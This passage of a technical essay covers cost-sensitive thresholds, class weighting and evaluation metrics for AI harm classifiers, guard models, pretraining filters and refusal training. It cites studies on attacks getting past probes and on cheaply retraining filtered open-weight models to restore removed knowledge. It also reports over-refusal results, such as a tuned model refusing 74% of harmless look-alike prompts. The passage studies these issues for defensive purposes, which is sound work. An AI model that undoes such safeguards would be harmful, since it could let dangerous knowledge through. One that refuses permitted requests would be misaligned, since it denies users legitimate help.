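### Charging the same cost twice

Developers can also put costs into the training. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, charges a model −ln f for a positive and −ln(1 − f) for a negative, where f is the predicted probability. Now multiply the charge for positives by a weight w. Among cases with the same features, of which a share p are positive, the average loss is

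−w × p × ln f − (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

and it is lowest when

f ÷ (1 − f) = w × p ÷ (1 − p)

Weighting positives by w multiplies the predicted odds by w, just as repeating every positive w times would. A model trained with a weight of 1,000 and used with a cut-off of 0.5 therefore flags every case whose true odds exceed 1 to 1,000, which matches Elkan's rule. If the developer also lowers the cut-off to 1/1,001, the model flags every case whose true odds exceed 1 to 1,000,000.

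Elkan proves a general version for resampling. To make a learner that uses the cut-off p₀ behave as if it used p\*, multiply the number of negatives by

[p\* ÷ (1 − p\*)] × [(1 − p₀) ÷ p₀]

Elkan supplies the formula but advises against relying on it. He recommends training on the data as they are, then applying the costs to the resulting probabilities.

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, tested this advice on nine public datasets from fraud detection, marketing, customer retention and lending. They measured savings, a score that is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model no better than treating every case alike.

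| Model | Neither | Cost-based cut-off only | Weighted training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Neural network | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

For the neural network, applying the costs twice was about as bad as ignoring them. Recalibrating the weighted models before applying the cut-off brought savings back to 0.36 or 0.37, because recalibration removes the effect of the weights on the probabilities.

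Developers can also set the relative weight of misses and false alarms without noticing. Many weight each class by the inverse of its frequency, or move the cut-off to the prevalence. Either choice treats one miss as equal to (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence false alarms. That is 999 when 0.1% of exchanges are harmful but only 27 in a training set where 3.6% are, so the ratio depends on how the data was collected. In Vanderschueren and colleagues' tests, the prevalence cut-off gave the unweighted models savings of only 0.09 to 0.32. With a weighted logistic regression, it gave −1.33, far worse than treating every case alike.

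### The amount at stake

In fraud detection the cost of a miss varies from one payment to the next. Vanderschueren and colleagues charge a fixed sum for investigating any flagged payment, fraudulent or not, and the full amount of the payment for a missed fraud. An investigation is then worthwhile when

p > cost of the review ÷ amount of the payment

A €5 review is worth making on a €2,000 payment if the risk of fraud is above 0.25%. On a €20 payment the risk would have to exceed 25%, and on a €4 payment the review costs more than it could save. Setting separate cut-offs by payment amount gave the neural network savings of 0.41, compared with 0.35 for a single cut-off based on average costs.

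Refusing a payment outright has different costs from reviewing it. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing an honest one loses $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving an honest one earns a 2% commission. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $2,000 payment when it exceeds about 3%. The cut-off never falls below about 2%, however large the payment, because the commission grows with the possible loss.

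Even fraud costs are partly a matter of judgement. Showalter and Wu (2019), in *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud with Limited and Imbalanced Data*, cite an industry estimate that each dollar of fraud costs a company $2.40. With that multiplier, the cut-off for the €2,000 payment falls from 0.25% to about 0.10%. The estimate also leaves out the victim's own costs. Showalter and Wu tested detectors on the public European card data and found that F1 was uncorrelated with the money saved. F1 counts a missed €5 fraud and a missed €2,000 fraud as the same error, so the comparisons of SMOTE by F1 on those data don't show which detector would lose a bank the least money.

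### The risk at which a doctor would act

A needless operation is hard to price in euros, so clinical researchers instead ask at what risk a doctor or patient would choose to act, and work out the costs from the answer. This risk is called the threshold probability, t. By Elkan's rule, t ÷ (1 − t) is the cost of a false alarm as a fraction of the cost of a miss. A surgeon who would operate at a 10% risk of cancer treats one missed cancer as equal to nine needless operations.

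Net benefit uses this exchange rate as its penalty for needless treatment:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

where n is the number of patients. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a malignant tumour, and a model with a cut-off of 30% sends 140 of them for surgery along with 200 patients whose tumours are benign. The net benefit is 0.140 − 0.200 × 0.3/0.7, or about 0.054. This is as good as finding 54 cancers per 1,000 patients with no needless operations. Operating on everybody would score −0.143, and operating on nobody scores zero.

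A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against t, using t as the model's cut-off at each point, and adds lines for treating everybody and treating nobody. Doctors who disagree about t can each look up the net benefit at their own value. If the model has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable values, they can use it without settling the disagreement.

The formula also shows that a detector is worth having, with a net benefit above zero, exactly when its precision is higher than t. The AI-supported screening in the MASAI trial had a precision of 30%, so, leaving aside the cost of the screening itself, it is better than no screening for anyone who would call a woman back at a risk below 30%. The guard model with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate had a precision of about 9% when 0.1% of exchanges were harmful, so it is worth running only if a miss is at least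 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Weapons advice easily meets that condition, but mild rudeness may not.

### When nobody can name the price

AI developers have no agreed cost for refusing a legitimate question, let alone for helping somebody cause a catastrophe. If no number of refusals could outweigh a catastrophe, then cFN is unlimited, Elkan's cut-off falls to zero, and the rule flags every exchange that has any chance of being harmful. A calibrated model gives almost every exchange a probability above zero, so the system would refuse almost everything.

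Very large finite costs pose a practical problem too, because they require probabilities that are hard to verify. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is a probability of one in a million, and the model's probabilities must be reliable at that level. Even if reviewers checked three million exchanges from the lowest-scoring group and found no harm, they could be only 95% confident that the rate there was below one in a million.

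It is more useful to count only the harm that a flag would prevent. The expected harm from missing a harmful request is the harm of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that this answer leads to it and a refusal would have prevented it. Suppose a catastrophe is as bad as ten billion needless refusals, and one in ten million harmful answers causes a catastrophe that a refusal would have stopped. A miss is then as bad as 1,000 needless refusals, and the cut-off is again about 0.1%. Both figures are guesses, and a tenfold error in either would move the cut-off about tenfold. A decision curve would still show the range of guesses over which a guard does more good than harm. Developers can instead set a tolerable refusal rate and leave the relative weight of misses and false alarms implicit, as Cunningham and colleagues did in their tests.

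### Class weights that fade

Cost weights affect a model only if it has to trade one error against another. A straight line through overlapping classes must get some cases wrong, and the weights influence which ones. But a large neural network can often fit every training case almost perfectly. Its loss on each case is then close to zero, and stays small even when multiplied by a weight of a thousand.

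Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested the effect of class weights by training networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 pictures of each and one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test pictures the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the predictions. When the researchers pooled nine random starts for each of 17 weightings, 82% of the weightings agreed on the typical test picture. Networks that differed only in their random start agreed 78% of the time, so the weights seem to have mattered no more than the random start did.

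The same thing happened when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, which is their closest test to a guard model. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. If a developer relies on L2 regularisation, its strength determines how much a missed harm counts, which is a poor way to set that weight.

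*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal theory of the effect, which comes mainly from the shape of cross-entropy. For a positive with a high score z, on the log-odds scale, the loss is roughly e^−z, so raising the score by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, offsets a weight of 1,000. As training pushes the scores ever higher, 6.9 becomes a negligible part of them.

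*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes a loss that falls as a power of the score, which is slower than cross-entropy. If the loss falls as 1/z³, for example, where z is the score, a score must be ten times higher to offset a weight of 1,000, and that ratio doesn't shrink as training goes on. In image networks that fitted their training data perfectly, weights combined with such a loss gave statistically significant gains over cross-entropy. The effect of the weights therefore depends on the loss. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that weights can still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps.

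A guard model may therefore keep much of the effect of its loss weights after a few passes of fine-tuning but lose it with longer training. The effect of undersampling should not fade this way, because a network can't fit cases it never sees. A cut-off applied after training also keeps its effect, although an overfitted network usually needs recalibrating first.

Logit adjustment adds a constant to the score instead of multiplying the loss. In the simplest version, the developer subtracts the log-odds of the prevalence from every score after training. At 0.1% prevalence this adds 6.9 to each score, which has the same effect as moving the cut-off to 0.1% and so implicitly treats one miss as being as bad as 999 false alarms. Another version includes the constant in the loss during training and leaves it out afterwards, so that the network learns scores suited to balanced classes. But for a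 positive with a high score z, the loss is ln(1 + 999e^−z), which is almost the same as 999e^−z, the loss with a class weight of 999. The effect of this version can therefore presumably fade, as the effect of a class weight can.

Focal loss gives more weight to difficult cases. Computer-vision researchers developed it to find objects in photographs, where nearly everything is background. It multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and γ is often 2. With γ = 2, a case with q = 0.9 keeps 1% of its normal loss, and a case with q = 0.1 keeps 81%. This stops the many easy negatives from dominating training, but a mislabelled case also looks difficult and so gets a high weight.

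Focal loss does not account for the relative harm of misses and false alarms, and it distorts probabilities. With γ = 2, even a perfect learner would output about 7% for an item whose true risk is 0.1%. The ranking stays the same, but applying a 0.1% cut-off to those scores without recalibration would flag far too many items.

### Weighting tokens instead of classes

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ instead uses weights to find where in an exchange the harm lies. Its guard includes a probe, a simple model that scores every token (a word or piece of a word) from the guarded AI's internal activity. The probe has to score a reply while it is still being written, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary cross-entropy would push the score for the shared paragraph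 towards 50%, because half of its labels are "harmful".

Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens to smooth out isolated spikes, and then weight each position by its own score:

loss = Σ wₜ × cross-entropy(y, zₜ), with wₜ = exp(zₜ ÷ τ) ÷ Σₛ exp(zₛ ÷ τ)

Here y is the label of the exchange, zₜ is the smoothed score at position t, and τ, which is set to 1, controls how sharply the weights concentrate. If 99 positions score −3 and one scores 4, the high-scoring position gets about 92% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, training mostly raises the score at that position and has little effect on scores in the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, nearly all of the penalty falls on the high-scoring position, which is appropriate because a single false alarm would cut off the rest of the reply.

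A class weight makes every harmful exchange count more than every harmless one by a fixed factor. The token weights sum to one within each exchange, so they don't affect the balance between the classes, and they change as the probe learns. They therefore don't represent the cost of a miss, which still has to enter through the threshold.

The method seems to produce a better detector and not just higher scores. Cunningham and colleagues compared versions of the probe on about 7,000 attempts by human testers to extract weapons-related information, and set each version's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chats. The version with neither smoothing nor token weights let through the most attacks. Adding either one reduced that number, and adding both reduced it the most.

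### A document, a user or a reviewer's time

The errors of a harm classifier cost something different in each of its three uses.

| Use | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on pretraining text | the model loses a useful document | the model may learn something dangerous |
| Guard model | a user with a legitimate request gets interrupted | a harmful answer reaches the user |
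| Monitor with human review | a reviewer spends time on a harmless exchange | the harm continues unnoticed |

Elkan's rule gives separate cut-offs for the monitor, the guard model and the filter. As in fraud detection, the company pays to review each item the monitor flags, whether or not the flag is correct. A €5 review of an item with a 0.1% chance of being harmful is worthwhile if catching the harm is worth more than €5,000. A guard model needs a higher cut-off if an interruption is worse than paying for a review. For a filter, losing one document among hundreds of millions matters very little, which favours a low cut-off. But the losses add up, and they come disproportionately from subjects close to the forbidden one.

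### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. They deliberately removed too much in order to miss less. Their strong filter discarded any document containing at least two blocklist terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker variant sent the blocklisted documents in the final phase to a classifier and removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. The classifier had classified nearly half of the blocklisted documents as harmless.

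The filtered models did no better than chance on biothreat questions when they couldn't compare the possible answers, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a smaller effect at Anthropic. They scored each document with a classifier and removed those above a threshold, but don't state what share of the text they removed. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Performance on general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose did not drop significantly. More aggressive thresholds mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology.

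Chen and colleagues also had a larger model recheck the documents that the first classifier flagged. The larger model had scored best of their classifiers on synthetic test documents, but this two-step filter slightly raised weapons knowledge instead of lowering it. They suggest the reason is that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones. A second check meant to spare harmless documents can therefore stop a filter from reducing harmful knowledge.

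Both studies probably understate the cost of false alarms, because they made up for the text that filtering removed. Chen and colleagues drew on a larger pool of text so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets were the same size, and O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text. Their results show that a developer with text to spare can lose some of it without much harm, but false alarms might do more harm to a developer who is short of good text on a subject.

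A false alarm does less harm if the filter removes less text each time. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They varied the threshold so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than removing documents did. With a lower threshold, even a poor classifier could filter effectively if the model was large enough to learn the permitted subjects from what remained, though performance fell on all subjects.

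A filter's value also depends on how easily someone can reverse its effects. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model because its parameters are public. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, far more than models with safeguards added after training. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing this protection would cost less than $100 in computing. In their own experiments, removing viral proteins from the training data hardly affected performance on other proteins, but about $80 of computing restored what even the largest model had lost. An attacker would also need suitable data and some skill. Even so, the benefit of filtering an open-weight model may be much smaller than the harm the filter is meant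 to prevent, and the cost assigned to a miss should reflect that.

Two newer methods change these costs. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the text and also trained the model, at intervals, to get worse at predicting the unwanted material. They again used medicine as the stand-in for harmful content. In a billion-parameter model, restoring the lost performance took over 20 times as much retraining text as it did after filtering alone.

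Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that keeps flagged documents in the training data. The model stores what it learns from each sensitive subject in a separate module, which the developer can delete for the public and keep for trusted users. A vetted laboratory can still use what the model learned from a harmless virology paper that the classifier flagged by mistake. The method matched filtering in models of up to five billion parameters, but Anthropic has not used it in any production model.

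## What happened when these methods were tested on harmful-content data?

Developers have tried most of the standard methods on harmful content, but their published tests rarely show how much each one contributed. Guard models improved greatly when developers fine-tuned them on examples from the target task. It is unclear how much the class ratio also matters, although one small test suggests that discarding harmless examples lowers precision. For chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, the choice of training examples can matter more than their number.

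### AUROC or AUPRC?

Most of these tests report a summary score, either AUROC or AUPRC. AUROC, called AUC in the clinical studies of resampling, is the area under the ROC curve. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots a detector's precision at each level of recall. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence.

Many machine-learning papers say that AUPRC is the better score when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and another 135 cite only works that don't make it. McDermott and colleagues argue that the claim is wrong, and they prove how the two scores are related. Set the threshold at the score of each positive in turn, and note the false positive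 rate and the flag rate there. Then, averaging over all the positives,

AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false positive rate ÷ flag rate)

Dividing by the flag rate makes false alarms count for more near the top of the ranking, where few cases have been flagged. If the top-ranked case is negative and the second is positive, swapping them raises the precision at that positive from 1/2 to 1. If the 1,000th case is negative and the 1,001st is the 500th positive, swapping them raises the precision at that positive from 500/1,001 to 500/1,000, about a thousandth as much, although both swaps raise AUROC by the same amount.

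The right score therefore depends on where errors matter in the ranking, not on how rare the positives are. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when a model's use is not yet known, or when misses are far worse than false alarms, as in early cancer screening. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are the worse error, as when choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

This advice only partly fits guard models. Missing a request for weapons instructions can lead to serious harm, but a guard that flags more than a small share of traffic will interrupt too many legitimate users. Suppose there are two guards. Guard A scores 90% of harmful exchanges above all but 0.1% of harmless ones, and ranks the other 10% at random among the harmless ones. Guard B scores every harmful exchange above 98% of harmless ones but below the remaining 2%.

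| Measure | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| AUPRC, half of exchanges harmful | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| AUPRC, 0.1% of exchanges harmful | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 90% | 0% |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 2% | 90% | 100% |

Guard B has the higher AUROC but would be useless to a developer who can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand harmless exchanges, while guard A has the higher AUPRC but is the wrong choice for a developer who can tolerate twenty. Reporting recall at the false positive rate the developer can accept is more informative. Cunningham and colleagues did something similar when they set every version of their probe to refuse 0.1% of real chats.

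*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, selects models by average precision, a close relative of AUPRC, because a screening tool acts on the highest-ranked cases. This is a sound reason based on how the tool is used, not on class imbalance alone.

AUPRC can also favor groups in which positives are more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positives, and repeatedly made the change to the ranking that most improved overall AUPRC. This mainly improved the ranking within the first group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it made the ranking within the second group worse. The effect was weaker on four real datasets, and results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. A developer who picks a guard by its AUPRC over all kinds of harm may similarly end up with one that is better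 at detecting common harassment but worse at detecting rare weapons requests.

### Precision on an enriched test set

Researchers usually add harmful examples to their test sets, which raises precision. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the odds that a flag is correct change in proportion to the odds of harm:

odds in use = odds on the test set × (odds of harm in use ÷ odds of harm on the test set)

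A detector with 90% precision on a test set that is half harmful makes nine correct flags for each false one. When 0.1% of exchanges are harmful, the same detector makes nine correct flags for every 999 false ones, so its precision is 0.9%.

No such formula can convert AUPRC, because it summarises a whole curve. F1 has problems beyond its dependence on prevalence. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 measures, and F1 is the only one with neither of the two properties the researchers looked for. They recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, the distribution of predicted probabilities and a measure of usefulness such as net benefit. Most tests on harmful content report F1 but not calibration.

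### Six remedies for five guard models

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* tested the widest range of remedies. Seven open-weight chat models answered about 6,000 prompts, producing 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs. A language model labelled 3.66% of the pairs as harmful, and two people checked a sample of its labels. The researchers then fine-tuned five guard models on the pairs.

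The researchers compared ordinary training with five remedies: a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, oversampling combined with weights, and focal loss. Oversampling and undersampling both raised the harmful share of the training data to 20%. For each guard, the researchers kept the strategy with the highest recall on validation data, using F1 to choose between strategies whose recall was within 0.02. They then set the threshold that gave the best F1. The last column below shows each guard's precision recalculated for traffic in which 0.1% of exchanges are harmful.

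| Guard model | Strategy selected | Recall | Precision on the test set (3.56% harmful) | Precision at 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 detector | ordinary training | 75.5% | 64.4% | 4.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | oversampling | 75.1% | 61.3% | 4.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | weighted loss | 87.6% | 74.9% | 7.5% |
| WildGuard | oversampling | 75.9% | 57.6% | 3.6% |
| LAYA | focal loss | 71.5% | 60.3% | 4.0% |

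No strategy consistently performed best, and the paper reports test results only for each guard's best strategy, so readers can't tell how much any remedy helped. Llama Guard's F1 rose from 0.250 to 0.807 after fine-tuning, but that gain combines the effects of the weighted loss and of learning the researchers' definition of harm from nearly 30,000 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning might have produced most of it. The paper says ordinary fine-tuning doesn't work well on such imbalanced data, yet that method performed best for one of the five guards.

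The selection rule also makes the list of winners hard to interpret. Recall does not account for false alarms, so a strategy can win at a fixed threshold just by raising every score, an advantage that disappears when the threshold is chosen later. Some wins may also be due to chance. The validation set contained only about 190 harmful pairs, so a recall near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than the 0.02 difference that counted as a tie.

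Removing the chat model's response from the guards' input made a much clearer difference. When the researchers gave the fine-tuned Llama Guard only the prompt, its AUPRC fell from 0.885 to 0.052, hardly better than guessing. The other four guards' AUPRC fell by between 0.19 and 0.31. All five had been trained on prompts and responses together, so guards trained on prompts alone might do better.

The last column may understate precision somewhat. More than half of the prompts in the dataset were labeled malicious, so many of the harmless pairs were refusals of harmful requests. These refusals are probably easier to mistake for harm than ordinary conversations.

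### A guard for Taiwan

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, varied the class ratio and published results for each ratio. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to recognise unsafe prompts in the Chinese used in Taiwan, including local slang and phrases borrowed from Taiwanese Hokkien. The texts came from conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and post titles on a popular discussion board. Automatic tools picked out the texts most likely to be unsafe, and at least two people labelled each of these.

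The annotators found 669 unsafe texts, but only 48 came from the chatbot. To get more, Chu and colleagues took 882 harmless chatbot prompts and had a language model without safety training write three unsafe variants of each. People checked the variants and kept 633. The final collection had 18,134 prompts, of which 7.18% were unsafe.

Nearly half of the unsafe prompts are synthetic, so this class ratio, which Chu and colleagues describe as natural, is partly their own choice. The 48 real unsafe prompts came from 21,012 different chatbot prompts, a rate of 0.23%. The tools may have missed others, so the true rate could be higher.

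The main comparison was between a version trained on 16,267 prompts at the 7.18% ratio and one trained on a balanced set of 2,336. A third version was trained on a balanced set without the synthetic prompts. All three were tested on the same 665 prompts, of which 20% were unsafe. The published rates correspond to the following error counts.

| Training data | Prompts | Precision | False positive rate | False alarms among 532 safe prompts | Misses among 133 unsafe prompts |
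|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.18% unsafe | 16,267 | 0.992 | 0.002 | 1 | 8 |
| Balanced | 2,336 | 0.962 | 0.009 | 5 | 5 |
| Balanced, no synthetic prompts | 1,078 | 0.935 | 0.017 | 9 | 3 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that training data closer to real use helps a guard avoid false alarms. If 0.1% of prompts were unsafe, the published rates would give the first version a precision of about 32% and the balanced version about 10%.

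But the comparison rests on one false alarm against five. If the two versions had the same false positive rate, a gap this large or larger would occur by chance at least one time in eight. One false alarm in 532 prompts is compatible with an underlying false positive rate between 0.005% and about 1%, so the first version's precision at 0.1% prevalence could be anywhere from 8% to 95%.

The two versions also differed in the size of their training sets. Both were trained on the same number of unsafe prompts, about 1,168, but the balanced version had only about a thirteenth as many safe ones, so its training set was about a seventh of the size. It may have raised more false alarms because it was trained on less harmless text. Balancing also raises a model's scores, and Chu and colleagues did not adjust the cut-off to compensate. The balanced version made four more false alarms and three fewer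 misses, as one would expect from a lower cut-off. Its AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a single cut-off, was 0.950, against 0.970 for the version with the larger training set.

The test supports keeping harmless examples more strongly than it supports any particular ratio. A cleaner experiment would weight the loss on the full dataset to imitate balance, then tune the cut-off for both versions.

The benefit of the synthetic prompts is just as uncertain. Adding them to the balanced set cut false alarms from nine to five but raised misses from three to five, and AUPRC hardly changed. It also more than doubled the number of training examples. Judging by the published counts, the unsafe test prompts were all real, which is good practice, but probably only about ten came from the chatbot. The test could therefore barely detect an improvement on chatbot prompts, which the synthetic examples imitate.

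These differences are all small compared with the benefit of local training data. Before any fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts and raised 14 false alarms. After fine-tuning on even the smallest balanced set, which had 1,078 prompts, it missed three and raised nine false alarms. On ToxicChat, a separate collection of real conversations, the main fine-tuned version had an F1 of 0.645, compared with 0.538 for the original model. The false alarm rates may be underestimates, because the safe prompts came from text that the automatic tools had scored as low in toxicity.

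### Imbalance without labels

Resampling and class weights both require labels. Unsupervised elicitation is meant for tasks that people cannot label reliably. It tries to extract, without labels, a language model's own judgement of whether a statement is true. Its users may not know that their data are imbalanced, so they may be unable to correct for it.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on solutions to school mathematics problems, varying the share of correct solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. In one method, contrast-consistent search, the model reads each solution twice, once followed by a word that affirms it and once by a word that denies it. The researchers subtract the average internal activity for each word, so that a probe cannot simply detect which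 word was added, and then train the probe to give the two readings confident and opposite scores.

If every training solution is correct, affirming a solution is always right, so subtracting the average should remove the signal for truth along with the signal for the word. The probes did get much worse in that case. The same reasoning applies when every solution is incorrect, but the probes then did at least as well as with balanced data, which surprised the researchers. Imbalance therefore doesn't harm these methods predictably, and a developer with no labels cannot easily check which case applies.

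Data for monitoring an AI system will usually resemble the case that went badly, because most of the examples are fine. Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on safe and malicious computer commands, and most did poorly when 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. That task is closer to harm detection, but a weaker model had helped write 58% of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones, so the methods may have picked up differences in authorship.

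One possible remedy is to have the model guess the labels and use those guesses to rebalance the data. The researchers warn that the guesses might reflect a feature more conspicuous than truth. In a related test, most methods lost over ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with one of two answers.

### Rare classes in German tweets

At GermEval 2026, a competition to detect harmful content in tweets from a German right-wing extremist network, the winning system combined several remedies for class imbalance. The four tasks were detecting calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, violent content and criminal defamation. In each task, the most common class made up 87% to 97% of the training data. Systems were scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a class with 27 training examples counted as much as one with 15,901.

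In *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) used GPT-5.4 to write 2,634 tweets for the rare classes, at most three for each real one. They fine-tuned five language models in two ways. Some versions had an added classification layer and were trained with focal loss and class weights. Others wrote out the name of the class and were trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Nine models voted on each tweet, and the system came first in all four tasks, with macro-F1 scores from 54.8% for violence to 89.6% for calls to action.

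Steigerwald and colleagues credit their win to the voting and say they did not measure the value of the synthetic tweets, so the win doesn't show that the remedies helped. Their second submission used synthetic data throughout, while their third included some models trained without it. The third scored 1.5 points higher on attacks on the democratic order and 0.7 higher on defamation, but 3.2 lower on violence. It also had twelve voting models instead of nine, so the synthetic data may not explain these differences.

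Focal loss and class weights had no clear advantage either. In cross-validation, the versions trained with ordinary cross-entropy scored higher in 12 of the 20 pairings of model and task. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because the two versions also produce their answers differently, but a large benefit would probably have been visible.

The researchers also trained some models without any examples of the common class, the most extreme form of undersampling. These specialists learned only to tell the rarer classes apart, so they never voted for the common one. In the winning system for attacks on the democratic order, they cast three of the nine votes. They could change the result only when no more than four of the other six models agreed, and they did so for 71% of those tweets, nearly always by moving a tweet out of the common class. On violence, systems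 with these specialists scored higher in cross-validation but lower on the hidden test. If the test data had the same class ratio as the training data, only about seven of its 4,108 tweets glorified violence, and one more correct answer among those seven could raise the macro-F1 by about two points.

### Refusals as flags

A chat model also acts as a classifier when it refuses some requests and answers others. Developers usually train this behavior by fine-tuning the model on a mixture of harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with normal answers. Refusing a harmless request, known as over-refusal, is a false alarm. Because a refusal is part of the text the model writes, developers have no separate score with a threshold they can easily adjust, so the training mixture is a main means of control.

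In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals, to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned three early open models. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the models substantially safer without a measurable loss of general ability. But with 2,000, or 9% of the mixture, the main model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds.

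Newer models can still show the same trade-off. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests reduced unsafe responses from 26% to 0.1%. Over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, rose from 2% to 74%. Ordinary users write far fewer such prompts, so over-refusal in normal use would be much lower.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces the problem to similarity. When a training step makes a model more likely to refuse one harmful request, it also affects requests the model represents similarly, including harmless ones with alarming words. If this is right, adding harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones should help more than adding general instructions.

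*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted the harmless elements that a model had learned to associate with refusal and built harmless training examples from them. Training on 248 of these examples gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than training on about 22,000 general instructions, although a developer looking only at the class ratio would have expected the larger set to do better.

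The best ratio also seems to vary between models and datasets. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried combinations of 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 examples meant to reduce over-refusal, and settled on 1,200 of each. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) raised the share of general data in the safety training of a small Brazilian model from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal did not move steadily in one direction, and the curve bent when general data made up 40% to 50% of the mix. Changing the class ratio in a simple classifier would shift its flag rate much more regularly.

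The choice of harmful examples matters as well. Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task can weaken its refusals, and developers often mix in safety examples to prevent this. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that random safety examples had inconsistent effects and sometimes made matters worse. They instead selected harmful requests for which the model's own answer was furthest from a refusal. Safety examples equalled 1% of the training data in both cases, but attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 59% of the time with random selection and 14% with their method, averaged over seven tasks.

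## How can more harmful examples be found or made?

Developers can search real traffic for harmful examples or have a language model write them. A search guided by the current detector's scores can find harm ten or twenty times as fast as random sampling, but it mostly finds harm similar to what the detector already recognizes. A language model can write examples of harms that hardly ever appear in traffic, but its style and gaps carry over into the detector. When OpenAI added both kinds of example to the same training set, the real ones usually helped much more.

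### What a new example adds

If 5% of harmful exchanges are about fraud, the chance that n independently drawn harmful exchanges include none about fraud is 0.95ⁿ. That is 60% for ten exchanges and 0.6% for a hundred. Adding copies of the same ten exchanges leaves the chance at 60%.

New examples that closely resemble one another add something, but less than their number suggests. If n examples have a correlation of ρ on some feature, they estimate its average only as precisely as

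n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent examples would. For exact copies ρ is 1, so any number of them is worth one example. A thousand texts with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten. A language model that keeps writing variations on one theme can therefore produce a huge dataset that contains little information.

### OpenAI's search in 2022

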